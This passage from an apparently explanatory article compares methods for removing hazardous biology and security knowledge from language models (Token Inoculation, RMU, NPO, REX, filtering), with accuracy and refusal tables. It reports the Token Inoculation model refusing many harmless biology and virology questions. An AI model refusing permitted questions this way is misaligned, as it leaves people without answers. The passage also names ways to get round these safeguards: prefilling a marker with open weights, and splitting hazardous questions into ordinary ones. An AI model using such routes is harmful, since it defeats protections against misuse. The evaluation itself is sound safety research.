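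The markers still separate hazardous text from safe text only roughly. The laboratory list includes the abbreviations for the two highest biosafety levels, which are grades of laboratory precautions, so a sentence about protecting staff could easily get a marker. Lee and colleagues reproduce one paper in which the marker precedes a sentence about which immune cells control the virus that causes glandular fever. But a misplaced marker does less harm than a filtering mistake, because the model still learns the marked sentence.

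### Does it keep 93%?

Lee and colleagues tested five models. They summarise the results as hazardous accuracy staying near 18% while the models keep 93% of their original MMLU performance, but those figures are for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, "MMLU average" combines biology, virology and the subjects outside science and technology, and brackets give the share of the original score.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | Token Inoculation | RMU | MMLU average, original | Token Inoculation | RMU |
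|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2% | 17.9% | 22.9% | 79.7% | 74.2% (93%) | 72.7% (91%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 26.4% | 33.5% | 75.8% | 71.0% (94%) | 69.0% (91%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 63.9% | 49.8% (78%) | 56.0% (88%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 30.2% | 37.0% | 71.9% | 56.2% (78%) | 51.6% (72%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 73.2% | 74.1% (101%) | 52.0% (71%) |

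The figures in brackets are simple ratios because the retention formula doesn't suit a model that refuses. A refusal scores zero, whereas a guess is right a quarter of the time. This also makes the comparison with RMU a little unfair. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU scored 22.9% and Token Inoculation 17.9%. Both are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the difference may only reflect how often each model refuses, though Lee and colleagues take it as a sign that RMU left more hazardous knowledge intact.

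The comparison with plain refusal training is more convincing. That training used the same refusals and ordinary data but left out the hazardous answers. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's WMDP-Bio score to 1.9%, but also lowered its MMLU average to 47.9%.

### Ordinary biology and virology

The MMLU average hides losses in the subjects closest to the hazard. When Lee and colleagues set the questions as a plain exam, Qwen2.5-14B's virology score fell only from 53.6% to 48.2%. In a chat format, which is closer to how people use these models, the score fell to 45.2% and the model refused a quarter of the virology questions. It also refused a fifth of the biology questions, and its biology score fell from 89.6% to 66.4%.

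The same model still had the knowledge, since it scored 53.6% in virology and 84.9% in biology when given the marker. But if it refuses to explain a school biology question, the person asking still goes without an explanation.

Questions without answer options show what kind of failure each method causes. A language model judged the answers to MMLU's virology questions as follows.

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Right | Refused | Wrong |
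|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 0.0% | 65.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 29.5% | 30.1% | 40.4% |
| Plain refusal training | 21.7% | 48.2% | 30.1% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 0.0% | 75.3% |
| NPO | 5.4% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

Token Inoculation gave far fewer wrong answers than RMU, because many of its failures were refusals. That is an advantage for someone with a protective question. Its five-point lead in right answers could be luck, because there are only 166 virology questions, many of them faulty, and each method had one run.

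Lee and colleagues also tested whether knowing the hazardous answers makes refusals more precise, by varying the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing virology ones, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. The correlation is moderate, but it fits the idea that a model needs some knowledge of a harm to recognise it.

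Recognising hazardous questions was not enough in computer security, where harmless questions resemble them even more closely. To limit refusals there, Lee and colleagues added 1,500 questions about defence to the training data, so they relied partly on listing the knowledge to keep.

### Can someone get the hazardous answers out?

Users might be able to get hazardous answers from a model that has trained on them. Lee and colleagues say the method is only for models behind an API, where the provider's software controls the start of each answer and never puts the marker there. A user can still type the marker into a question, but in their test this raised the refusal rate on hazardous questions from 86.3% to 88.8%. They also describe the method as one part of a layered defence.

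This answers the objection for attacks that use the marker. It is a weaker answer to other ways of getting round a refusal, such as splitting a hazardous question into several ordinary ones. It also gives no protection once someone has the parameters. When the answer began with the marker, Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio, slightly higher than before any training. Lee and colleagues accept that an open-weight release would also need other defences.

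REX, the method that deletes added modules, is a compromise for open-weight models. It works on models made up of many small networks called experts, with a router that chooses a few for each token. Jin and colleagues copy the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They then train the copies only on hazardous text and the originals only on general text, so that the hazardous knowledge collects in the copies. They delete the copies before release, but the developer can keep the full model for authorised researchers. If protective knowledge ends up in the copies by mistake, the public loses it but the developer can still use it.

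### Where the line falls in each design

| Design | Who draws the line | Stage | What an error costs | How researchers measured what survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | A language model chose keywords from WMDP papers, and a classifier trained partly on those papers reviewed some of the flagged documents | Before training | The model never learns the harmless text in a removed document, so the developer must train it again or supply the text in the prompt | MMLU, split into biology and other subjects with virology in neither group, and three general tests |
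| Exclusive Unlearning (Sasaki and colleagues) | Whoever chooses the retain set | After training | The model loses most harmless knowledge that is unlike the retain set, and usually refuses questions about it | Medical or maths tests for the listed field, and general tests for the rest |
| Token Inoculation (Lee and colleagues) | Two keyword lists and a threshold, all chosen by the researchers | After training, in two further rounds | The model refuses a harmless question but keeps the knowledge, while anyone who obtains the parameters can get the hazardous answers too | MMLU biology, virology and non-science subjects, with refusals counted as wrong |
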